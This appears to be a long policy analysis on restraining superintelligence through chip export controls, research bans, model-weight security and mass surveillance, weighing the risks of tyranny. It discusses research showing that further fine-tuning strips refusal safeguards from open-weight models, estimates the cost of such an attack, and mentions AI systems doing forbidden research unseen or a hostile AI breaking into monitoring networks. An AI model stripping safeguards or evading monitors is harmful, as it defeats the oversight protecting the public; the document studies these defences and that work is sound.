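Export controls are the best available evidence of how well governments can track AI chips. The United States restricts sales of its advanced chips to China, but smugglers have found ways around the restrictions. In November 2025, the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In March 2026, it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of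 dollars' worth of chips. At $30,000 per H100, a billion dollars would buy about 33,000 of them.

A congressional committee also concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its model with Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to China. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

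The alleged smugglers wanted money, and there is no sign that any of their customers wanted to destroy humanity. But a private builder with enough money might be able to use the same networks. The prosecutions show that investigators can find large smuggling operations, but sometimes only after the chips are gone, and nobody knows how many operations they miss.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. Congress has been considering them since May 2025, when legislators introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would require the Commerce Department to make sure exported AI chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion.

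The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Neither Foster nor the association is a neutral source, because he wants the bill to pass and the association does not.

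The bill might also achieve less than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of signals from the chips. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move the evidence first. Rehman has no legal background, but this objection would apply to any inspection system that gives long notice. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

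As of 18 November 2026, the bill was not yet law. Legislators were negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defence act, with the final text due in December. In May, the Senate had passed a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from smugglers, but the House still had to approve it.

The Trump administration has also considered rules about how buyers use chips. A draft reported in March 2026 would have required licences even for some shipments of fewer than 1,000 chips. According to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report, a buyer could avoid the licence requirement only if the manufacturer monitored the chips and prevented anyone from linking them together. The restriction on linking chips resembles MIRI's limit on clusters, but the draft was not final.

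These measures all concern exports, so they would not stop someone in the United States from legally buying 1,000 chips and using them for a secret training run. MIRI's agreement would have to cover such buyers too, and the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

### Whether the agreement would work

Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that advances in AI or in the methods for developing it could make the agreement less effective, and that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it. A year later, no such agreement exists, and developers can now train better models with the same number of chips.

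Their judgement also depends on inspection methods that nobody has used on this scale. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that the American government and industry develop prototypes of verification technology, set up places to test it and build a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify, which suggests that none of these existed yet. Scher and colleagues can answer that inspectors could order owners to turn off any chips the inspectors cannot monitor, though this would make the agreement far more expensive.

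Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as evidence that monitoring chips and data centres is feasible. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and can inspect over 700 nuclear facilities. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread. The world has survived those failures, but a single hidden superintelligence might kill everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that earlier treaties show only that countries can agree to such measures, not that the measures will succeed.

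Some critics think the agreement is too lenient because it leaves the chips intact. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could use the chips to pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give everyone else perhaps a decade or more to respond. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and they hope that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

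IFP worries more about doing too much. It warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases, and it favours policies that would be worthwhile even if the risks are small. It also wants to avoid a regulatory system that governments are likely to misuse. These objections apply more strongly to a permanent global ban than to preparing the technology for one, and IFP supports that preparation.

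### What this would mean for ordinary people

Most people would never come near MIRI's limit. Hardly any individuals own 16 H100s, and a few old games consoles have far less computing power. People could keep using existing AI systems, but they would lose any benefits that more capable general systems might have brought, possibly including better medicine.

The agreement would affect researchers and small companies much more. A university with 20 H100s might have to send them to a monitored facility and use them over the internet. A team that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from two governments. Inspectors could look at the training data, which might contain medical records or other personal information, although the agreement would require supervision and a log of who had seen what. Engineers and data-centre technicians could face interviews about their work, and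 governments would monitor sales of more computing power than one H100 provides.

Aguirre argues that compute caps do not require "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance", because only a few large companies would have to cooperate. The chips could report how much computing they do without revealing anyone's data. His argument is plausible for the high limits he proposes, which apply only to large clusters. He admits that the caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and that the controls would extend to smaller and smaller clusters.

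Remote controls would also give a few officials a lot of power. Someone who can withhold permission from a chip can shut down the hospital or newspaper that depends on it. Aguirre grants that a national system would look much like nationalizing computation, and suggests requiring permission from several authorities so that no single one controls the chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their agreement too, but think that letting a handful of people build a superintelligence would create a much greater risk of tyranny. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon has less reason to accept the risk of government abuse.

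Monitoring would be far more intrusive if a home computer could train a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if they could.

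## Restricting research and guarding model weights

Research largely determines whether a home computer could ever train a dangerous AI, because better training methods reduce the compute needed, which makes any fixed limit on chips or compute less effective.

MIRI's agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP and lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* every year, 10^22 FLOP will achieve what 10^24 FLOP achieves today after ln(100)/ln(*g*) years, which is 4.2 years if *g* = 3 and two years if *g* = 10. An owner of sixteen H100s could then legally reach that capability in 18 days.

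Scher and colleagues are especially worried about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of normal progress. Another jump of that size would let sixteen H100s do in eight months what now takes them five years. Inspectors can respond to steady progress by lowering the chip limit, but a jump might come without warning.

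Chip limits would slow research too, since researchers need chips to test their ideas and some improvements help only in large training runs. Earlier limits would slow it more, because each year of delay leaves researchers with more chips for experiments. But the limits would not stop research, and a shortage would give people more reason to look for efficient methods.

### What a research ban would cover

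*Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for making research on AI algorithms illegal. It concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. But it says most people avoid crimes that seriously upset the police and intelligence agencies. It guesses that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, and suggests that the authorities could pursue the rest.

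The MIRI agreement would restrict four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the computing power it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Member countries could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited work. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, as long as their work did not advance AI's general abilities.

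Each government would create an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in the code for a medium-sized training run would also have reason to suspect secret research.

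Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. But they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban that deterred 99.9 per cent of each group would leave five technical staff at the companies, 70 conference-goers and 10,000 out of ten million people with basic knowledge.

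The ban probably would not deter someone who builds unsafe AI on purpose, but it could still hinder him, because he relies on other people's discoveries. At present he can read about better methods in published papers and download the code. Under a ban, he would have to find the methods himself or join a criminal network that the police might have infiltrated.

### Rediscovery, ordinary computing and automated research

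A ban can hide an idea, but other people may have the same idea later. Suppose, for illustration, that an improvement takes 2,500 researcher-years to find and that researchers' efforts simply add up. Five thousand researchers would find it in six months. If a ban left only five at work, they would need 500 years. But a government that secretly employed 500 researchers would need only five years, and 5,000 AI systems as good as human researchers could find it in six months.

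Research is less predictable than the calculation implies. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and a small group with the right idea might achieve more than thousands without it. The calculation also assumes that everyone has enough chips for experiments, but a lone builder would not. A ban therefore looks much more effective against individuals than against states, and its effectiveness against individuals depends on how much of the research AI can do for them.

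Ideas are also hard to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an adversary could obtain a company's methods. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outsiders can work out others from how a product behaves. For example, once companies sold models that reasoned at length before answering, rivals knew that this approach worked. An idea gives its owner an advantage for anywhere from weeks to years.

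Strong protection would change how researchers live and work. Companies would divide projects so that few people understood a whole method, have researchers work in shielded buildings, and restrict their travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures might require government help. They take no position on which ideas companies should keep secret. Their measures would protect a company that continued its research, whereas MIRI wants the research to stop.

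Much of the research that makes AI cheaper also improves ordinary computing. Faster chips help with weather forecasts, films and games, and many businesses could use better ways of linking distant computers. A mathematician who found a faster way to multiply large grids of numbers would make AI training cheaper, perhaps without thinking about AI. Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI. That seems unlikely if better AI chips are banned, because factories use some of the same processes to make phone chips. Officials could interpret the ban narrowly and miss important advances, or broadly and restrict much of computer science.

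Interviews, employment records and rewards for whistleblowers may not reveal research done by AI systems, because these methods depend on people knowing about the research, and a model has no colleagues who might report it. The agreement would let owners keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to verify that a model isn't doing forbidden research than to verify that nobody is training a new one. AI companies already look for customers who ask about biological weapons, and they could look for forbidden research in the same way, but they couldn't monitor a copy that somebody has downloaded and runs privately.

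In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially in this way. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this assumption is weaker now. If it no longer holds, the agreement would need more invasive controls on running AI.

### What secrecy achieved for nuclear weapons

The United States has restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data about making atomic weapons are secret from the moment they exist, unless the government decides to release them. This "born secret" rule can cover an idea that a private citizen thinks up. Nobody knows whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the supposed secret of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

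Secrecy slowed the spread of bomb designs but didn't stop it, and the shortage of fissile material did much to limit the spread of the bombs themselves. A shortage of chips offers less protection, because a better training method can greatly reduce the number a builder needs. The nuclear equivalent would be a cheap way to enrich uranium at home. Physicists have explored laser enrichment since the 1970s, and they can do basic research on new lasers without scrutiny of where it might lead. Nothing guaranteed that they would fail to find a method radically cheaper than centrifuges, though so far they have not found one.

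Cryptography is a closer match for AI because it consists of mathematics and software. Until 1996, American export law treated many encryption techniques as military goods. Governments also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents over the decades. Programmers in other countries still wrote their own encryption software. A global ban would avoid that weakness, but it would need much more cooperation.

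Governments can also offer researchers other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work to keep them from selling their skills. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs. These might keep experts from working for a builder who needed their help, though they would not change the builder's mind.

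### How long limits could last without mass surveillance

People who want to slow AI disagree about what these restrictions would eventually lead to. Pessimists think that controls about as intrusive as nuclear inspections could delay superintelligence by years, or perhaps decades, because training is so inefficient today. But they argue that if a superintelligence can in principle be trained on a laptop, preventing it for centuries would mean checking what every laptop computes. They also doubt that social disapproval would be enough, because people need only ordinary wishful thinking to believe that a superintelligence would turn out well, whereas they would have to be unusually cruel or deluded to start a pandemic.

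Optimists answer that nobody can train a superintelligence on a laptop until somebody invents the necessary chips and algorithms, and society could stop that work well before then. They think society won't have to choose between technical progress and total surveillance for more than a century. In the meantime, engineers could design chips that run only approved programs and keep the owner's data private. Phones and games consoles already work much like this. Optimists also expect that ending large-scale investment would nearly be enough, because they doubt people working independently could make the crucial advances soon.

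If the compute requirement fell threefold a year, it would fall a thousandfold in 6.3 years, so a job that needs 16,000 H100s would then need only 16. Restrictions would have to slow that progress sixteenfold to make the same drop take a century, even if chips never improved. Optimists can reply that today's rate of progress depends on enormous investment and would collapse without it, but nobody has tested how far it would fall.

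Chips that run only approved programs would also be more intrusive than the restrictions on phones. People who dislike those restrictions can buy an unrestricted computer, but a law requiring such chips could take that choice away.

Most of this dispute stems from disagreement about how the next major advance will happen. If it needs thousands of engineers and huge experiments, governments can stop it by controlling companies and data centres. A small group of theorists working with ordinary computers would be much harder to stop. Disapproval would still slow such a group by depriving it of funding, students and colleagues, but a builder who already had a workable method would need none of these.

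### Keeping unreleased models from thieves

Research bans do not remove models that already exist, which a builder could steal instead of training his own. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimates that running a leading model cost less than half a cent in computing per thousand tokens, or word fragments.

The report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, describes five levels of security. Level 1 protects against amateurs, and Level 2 mostly consists of applying good industry practice everywhere. The higher levels are meant for more capable attackers:

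| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it requires | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees, well-resourced terrorist groups | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
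| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections, and supervised access for everyone | 8 |

Security level 3 (SL3) is the lowest level designed to stop a well-funded cult, or an employee who wants everyone dead, from stealing model weights. But a company might need SL5 to stop a powerful government, and if that government stole the weights, its copy could leak to someone else.

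Leading models are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them would slow a thief down. If a model takes up two terabytes and special hardware lets only 100 kilobytes leave per second, copying it would take about 230 days, even for a thief with complete control of the computers behind that hardware. The same connection could still carry many thousands of words of legitimate answers every second. Some experts whom RAND interviewed considered these limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously interfere with normal use.

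Some of them also insisted that companies could not protect a model unless they cut the number of people with authorized access to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. At SL5, companies would put security ahead of keeping the product running. In mid-2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

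In *Security*, a later talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, because companies do not publish this information. If the estimate was right, most of these companies were not yet ready for a determined insider.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen model weights are useful immediately, whereas a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and skill to apply it. A small cult would therefore gain most from stealing weights, while a state might gain more from methods, which it could use to build many models. Cheap methods for improving a finished model are an exception, since a small group could apply them to a model it had downloaded.

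### Why nobody can recall a published model

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep a copy. The company can delete its own copy and a court can close the download page, but neither can find every other copy. The company also can't switch off private copies or add new safeguards to them, because they don't need to contact it to run. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model after its release. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

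A developer could try to make a model safe enough to publish. Training it to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection, because further training can reverse the refusals. Some researchers have therefore tried to make safeguards that survive tampering. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to an attacker's training procedure could defeat safeguards that had looked durable in earlier tests.

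Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models performed as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand.

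An attack on that scale is still cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the whole attack needs about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s could do that in about half an hour, for around $20 at the rental prices used earlier. A serious builder could afford to try much harder, if he could find enough suitable text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool.

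Filtering is more promising against a person who lacks specialist knowledge than against one who already has it. It might also fail against a superintelligence, which could work out the missing facts from ordinary science. And it depends on every developer of a capable model choosing to filter, since a builder could otherwise download an unfiltered model.

### The case for publishing weights

Publishing models has benefits, including for safety. Outside researchers can examine a published model in detail and test ways of protecting it without asking a company's permission. Hospitals and banks can use one to look for flaws in their own software without sending that software to anyone else. If companies kept their best models private, a criminal who stole one might face defenders who had nothing comparable.

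Open weights also limit how much power a few companies can have over everyone else. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, partly because a handful of people could control it. Someone who expects it to be built anyway could conclude that the public should have it too. But a person with a copy of the weights and one computer could not compete with a company running a million copies.

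The argument from defence is convincing for models whose misuse people can survive and learn from. Developers can fix a software flaw after attackers exploit it, and published models help many people find such flaws. But if a model could help one user kill everyone, defenders would have to stop every user who tried, with no chance to learn from a failure. A company could give defenders early access and publish the weights later, which would be enough if the defence only needed time, but would only postpone the danger if there were no workable defence.

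A company would also have to recognize a dangerous model before publishing it. That is hard, partly because a published model can become more capable as people find better ways to use it. A company can later publish a harmless model that it withheld by mistake, but can't undo the release of a dangerous one.

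## How much surveillance prevention would need

If somebody published a model able to kill everyone, governments could only try to catch anyone who meant to use it. To do that, they would have to watch far more than chip factories and AI companies. How many people they would have to watch depends mainly on how much hardware a builder needs.

### Five levels of surveillance

The table starts with the least intrusive kind of surveillance. Each level would normally come on top of the ones above it.

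| What the authorities watch | When this becomes necessary | Whom it affects directly |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and other suppliers | A dangerous AI needs thousands of new chips | A small number of companies |
| Data centres | Enough chips are already in use, so the authorities need to know what owners do with them | Owners and staff of large computing facilities |
| AI researchers | Better methods could soon let someone train a dangerous AI on a cluster too small for inspectors to find | Tens of thousands of specialists, possibly many more |
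| All computer use | An ordinary computer can train a dangerous AI, or run one that somebody has published | Nearly everyone |
| All people | Builders can hide their computing, or an AI has found a weapon that people can make without a computer | Everyone |

The agreement that MIRI drafted in 2025 covers the first three levels, and its authors doubt that governments could manage the fourth.

Technology might not move through the levels in order. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) names three developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI: the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Hardware and algorithms usually improve gradually, so governments could tighten their controls as they go. But the release of a dangerous model could take the world from the second level to the fourth in a day, even if training a model still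 cost a billion dollars. Barnett warns that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has arrived, and recommends acting well before it seems necessary.

Even if the authorities watched every person, they would still need to watch computers. Bostrom argues that they would not need to break encryption if they could see everything people type and everything on their screens. That would work against someone who writes the code himself, but an AI agent could write code and run a training job for months with nobody at the keyboard. A camera around the builder's neck would show him starting the agent but not what it did afterward.

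### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's example of the fifth level is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a device around the neck called a "freedom tag", a name he chose because it sounds Orwellian. Its cameras and microphones point in several directions and continuously send encrypted video and sound to remote computers. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

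If a program detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest someone who ignores repeated warnings. People can take off the tag only in places that have enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other people and programs monitor the officers.

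Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That is still just true. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, the system would cost $1.16 trillion a year, or 0.97 per cent of an annual output of roughly $120 trillion. Governments spend more than twice as much on their armed forces. But $140 would be 14 per cent of output in a country that produces $1,000 per person, so richer countries would have to pay much of the bill.

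Bostrom thinks the system might even save money, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But this assumes the system works as intended.

He does not endorse the scheme and suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking key laboratory equipment and running background checks on people who work with dangerous organisms. He adds that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

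He takes the extreme version seriously partly because such a system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on for its own purposes.

### What AI could watch in 2026

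Surveillance used to be limited by the number of people available to do it. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of about 16 million, as well as many informants. At the same ratio, a worldwide service would need more than 45 million staff. AI models can now read messages, transcribe speech and describe videos, so officers would need to review only what the models flagged.

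For a rough estimate of the cost, suppose a model divides each second of a person's video and sound into 100 tokens, the small pieces of data it processes. Sixteen waking hours a day add up to 21 million seconds a year, or 2.1 billion tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, a price some small commercial models have reached, the analysis would cost $210 per person a year. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper limit RAND gave in 2024 for running a leading model, it would cost about $10,500. Even the lower figure exceeds Bostrom's $140, and it excludes tags, networks and officers. Simpler programs could cut the cost of analysis by discarding hours in which nothing happens.

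Surveillance would also need a lot of hardware. A model that used 10 billion parameters for each token would need about 2 × 10^12 operations a second to monitor one person. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed could monitor 200 people, so monitoring everyone awake at a given moment would take about 28 million H100s. A world that restricted AI chips to prevent a superintelligence would still have to run tens of millions of them for surveillance. Those chips would need tighter security than any others, because anyone who seized them would have far more computing power than any training run has used so far.

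A government could afford to watch a smaller group this closely today. It is much less clear whether an AI would recognize someone building unsafe AI on purpose, and nobody seems to have published a test. Experience with chatbots is not encouraging. Safeguards barely hindered the novices in Zhang's study, and the Palm Springs bomber researched explosives with a chatbot without coming to the FBI's attention.

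### False alarms

A very accurate system would still accuse far more innocent people than guilty ones, because would-be destroyers are so rare. Suppose that there are 8,000 of them among 8 billion people, in line with Bostrom's guess of one in a million. A test that catches 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
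|---|---|---|
| Would-be destroyers | 7,992 | 8 |
| Everyone else | about 8 million | about 7.99 billion |

There would be about 1,000 false alarms for each true case. If *s* is the share of destroyers that the test flags and *f* is the share of innocent people that it flags, then

odds of guilt after a flag = odds of guilt before × *s*/*f*.

Here the odds before the test are one to a million and *s*/*f* is 999, so the odds after an alarm are about one to a thousand. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test would have to be a million times more likely to flag a destroyer than an innocent person. If only one person in a billion wanted to kill everyone, with *s*/*f* still at 999, the test would produce about a million false alarms for each correct one.

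Nobody could easily check such a test either. Researchers would need many known destroyers to measure how many it catches, but only a few are known, such as the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo. Those few had little in common with someone who would train an AI alone.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the authorities respond. A short conversation over an audio link would be a nuisance, but a prison sentence would ruin an innocent person's life. Bostrom thinks that if terrorists had already destroyed a few major cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. To stay within that number, the test could flag at most 0.01 per cent of innocent people, a tenth of the rate assumed above.

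#### Testing again

A second test with the same accuracy would remove most of the false alarms if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would flag only about 8,000 of the 8 million innocent people again, along with 7,984 of the destroyers, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. A third such test would leave only about eight innocent people flagged. But the three tests together would miss 24 destroyers, compared with eight for the first test alone, and a single destroyer might be enough to cause extinction.

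Errors are rarely that independent. Every test would probably flag a novelist who researches human extinction, and for the same reason. If the second test also flagged 20 per cent of the innocent people whom the first had flagged, 1.6 million of them would remain flagged.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse because it tests everyone repeatedly. If the system judged each person once a day and was wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, it would produce 8 million false alarms a day, and the average person would set one off about every three years. If each alarm took an officer ten minutes to review, the work would require about 167,000 officers on eight-hour shifts. That seems manageable for a whole world, but keeping the officers alert would be harder, because nearly everything they saw would be innocent.

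As an alternative to officers, Bostrom suggests showing each suspicious recording, with identities hidden, to 100 randomly chosen citizens and forwarding it to the authorities if at least ten of them think it warrants investigation. Suppose each citizen has a 20 per cent chance of flagging a real threat and a 5 per cent chance of flagging an innocent recording. If they judge independently, they would forward about 99.8 per cent of real threats and 2.8 per cent of innocent recordings. But 8 million alarms a day would require 800 million reviews a day, so everyone would have to do one about every ten days.

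#### Watching acts instead of people

The authorities could avoid much of this by looking for dangerous acts instead of dangerous people. MIRI's agreement does this by banning large private clusters, whatever their owners intend. If only 100,000 people controlled enough chips to build a dangerous AI, a test that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them would produce 100 false alarms, compared with 8 million if it were applied to everyone in the world.

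An attacker who has to take several visible steps gives the authorities several chances to notice him. If they notice each step with probability *d*, independently of the others, he completes *n* steps unnoticed with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. If they had a 50 per cent chance of noticing each of ten steps, only about one attacker in a thousand would go unnoticed.

Bostrom says that how feasible it is to intercept an attack depends on how long the attack takes, how visible it is and whether observers can distinguish it from behaviour nobody wants to ban. All three factors favour the authorities as long as a builder needs a large data centre. They would favour the builder if he could train a dangerous AI at home in a week, because the work would be quick, invisible and almost identical to what millions of people legally do with computers. Cheap hardware would therefore let more people build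 a dangerous AI and make each of them harder to catch.

### Tyranny

The most serious objection to mass surveillance is that a government could use it to stay in power forever. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand, as he recalled on Econlib (2008). He also described a "particularly scary scenario" in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the rationale for a world government, which then turns totalitarian.

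Past totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by 80,000 Hours, summarizes Caplan's explanation in *What the Future Holds*: such regimes ended either because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders relaxed their control. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies. It could also choose and watch its future leaders more carefully, and there would be no freer countries whose example might lead them to relax control.

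The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people harmed by such a government's policies also could not "vote with their feet" by moving abroad. The philosopher Toby Ord calls a permanent tyranny of this kind an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" and counts it as an existential catastrophe, even though humanity would survive. 80,000 Hours says it could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. On this view, using mass surveillance to reduce the risk of extinction creates another existential risk.

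Some people who want to stop AI development also take this risk seriously. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list authoritarian lock-in among the main dangers of advanced AI, alongside loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

Caplan's 5 per cent estimate does not show that surveillance is the greater danger. He called it a guess and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The estimate also covers every way a world tyranny might arise, so the probability would presumably be higher in a world that had already built a universal surveillance system. Caplan also dismissed AI, along with nearly every other global danger except nuclear war. Someone who thinks a deliberate builder has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone could accept everything he says about tyranny and still want the surveillance.

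Bostrom replies that a well-meant system built in calm times might make tyranny less likely by taking the place of a worse one built in a panic. This is possible, but a frightened government could also quickly extend a system it already had. Bostrom adds that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority abhors. Governments would be tempted to go further, because once the cameras were in place, using them against tax evasion or an illegal protest would take little extra effort.

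### Conformity, the watchers and missing countries

Surveillance can change how people behave even if nobody abuses it. Bostrom expects that people who feel permanently on the record might become more guarded and conventional, but he also thinks greater security might help people trust each other. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger. People have become used to security cameras in the street, but those cameras do not record what someone says to a friend at home. Unpopular ideas, which would include criticism of the surveillance itself, often begin in such conversations.

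A surveillance system could also help someone kill everyone. Isolated survivors are one of the main obstacles to extinction, and a system that tracked every person on Earth would show an attacker who controlled it where they were. People who wanted extinction would have a reason to apply for jobs at the monitoring stations, and a hostile AI would have a reason to break into the network. The supervision of officers that Bostrom describes would make it harder for one of them to misuse the system, but it would protect less against an attacker who had corrupted the software everyone relied on.

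If the public believed the system worked, governments might also spend less on other protection, such as vaccines and bunkers. Anything the system missed would then do more harm than it would have without the surveillance.

Finally, the system has to cover the whole world. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's population stayed out, about 80 of the 8,000 would-be destroyers would live there unwatched, and others could move there. Bostrom writes that if a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse surveillance, including a well-governed state whose reason was that its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates.

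Limiting chips would require fewer countries to cooperate than surveillance would. A country that has no AI chips and can't make them can't easily shelter a builder, however strict its privacy laws are. But a country with chips could let builders anywhere use its data centres over the internet.

### Whether a long ban needs a police state

People who want to ban superintelligence generally say they do not want anything like the High-tech Panopticon. Their critics reply that a ban would eventually require it.

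In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) argues that governments are unlikely ever to agree on a worldwide pause that works. Even if they did, she thinks the pause would do more harm than good, because the global institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

She expects the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years unless governments also stop hardware research. In ten years, the price of one H100 today would buy the computing power of 16, and the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored would fit on a desk. In twenty years, the same money would buy the power of 256. Better algorithms would have a similar effect.

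Other critics say that stopping progress in algorithms would require censoring what people normally regard as free speech. They also point to tax havens, which attract money by taxing it less, even though nearly every government would gain if all of them enforced a minimum tax on capital. A country that broke a ban on AI might gain much more than a tax haven does. These critics conclude that only a world government could keep a ban in place for more than a few decades, and that it might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

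*Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies, that treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism, and that one more ban would add little to state power. The proposed ban would bind governments as well as companies, so no state would be allowed to build a superintelligence while forbidding others to. The piece concedes that "meaningful AI development" might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, but says that humanity does not have to let them improve. If governments act soon, it argues, controls need not intrude on ordinary people any more than nuclear controls do.

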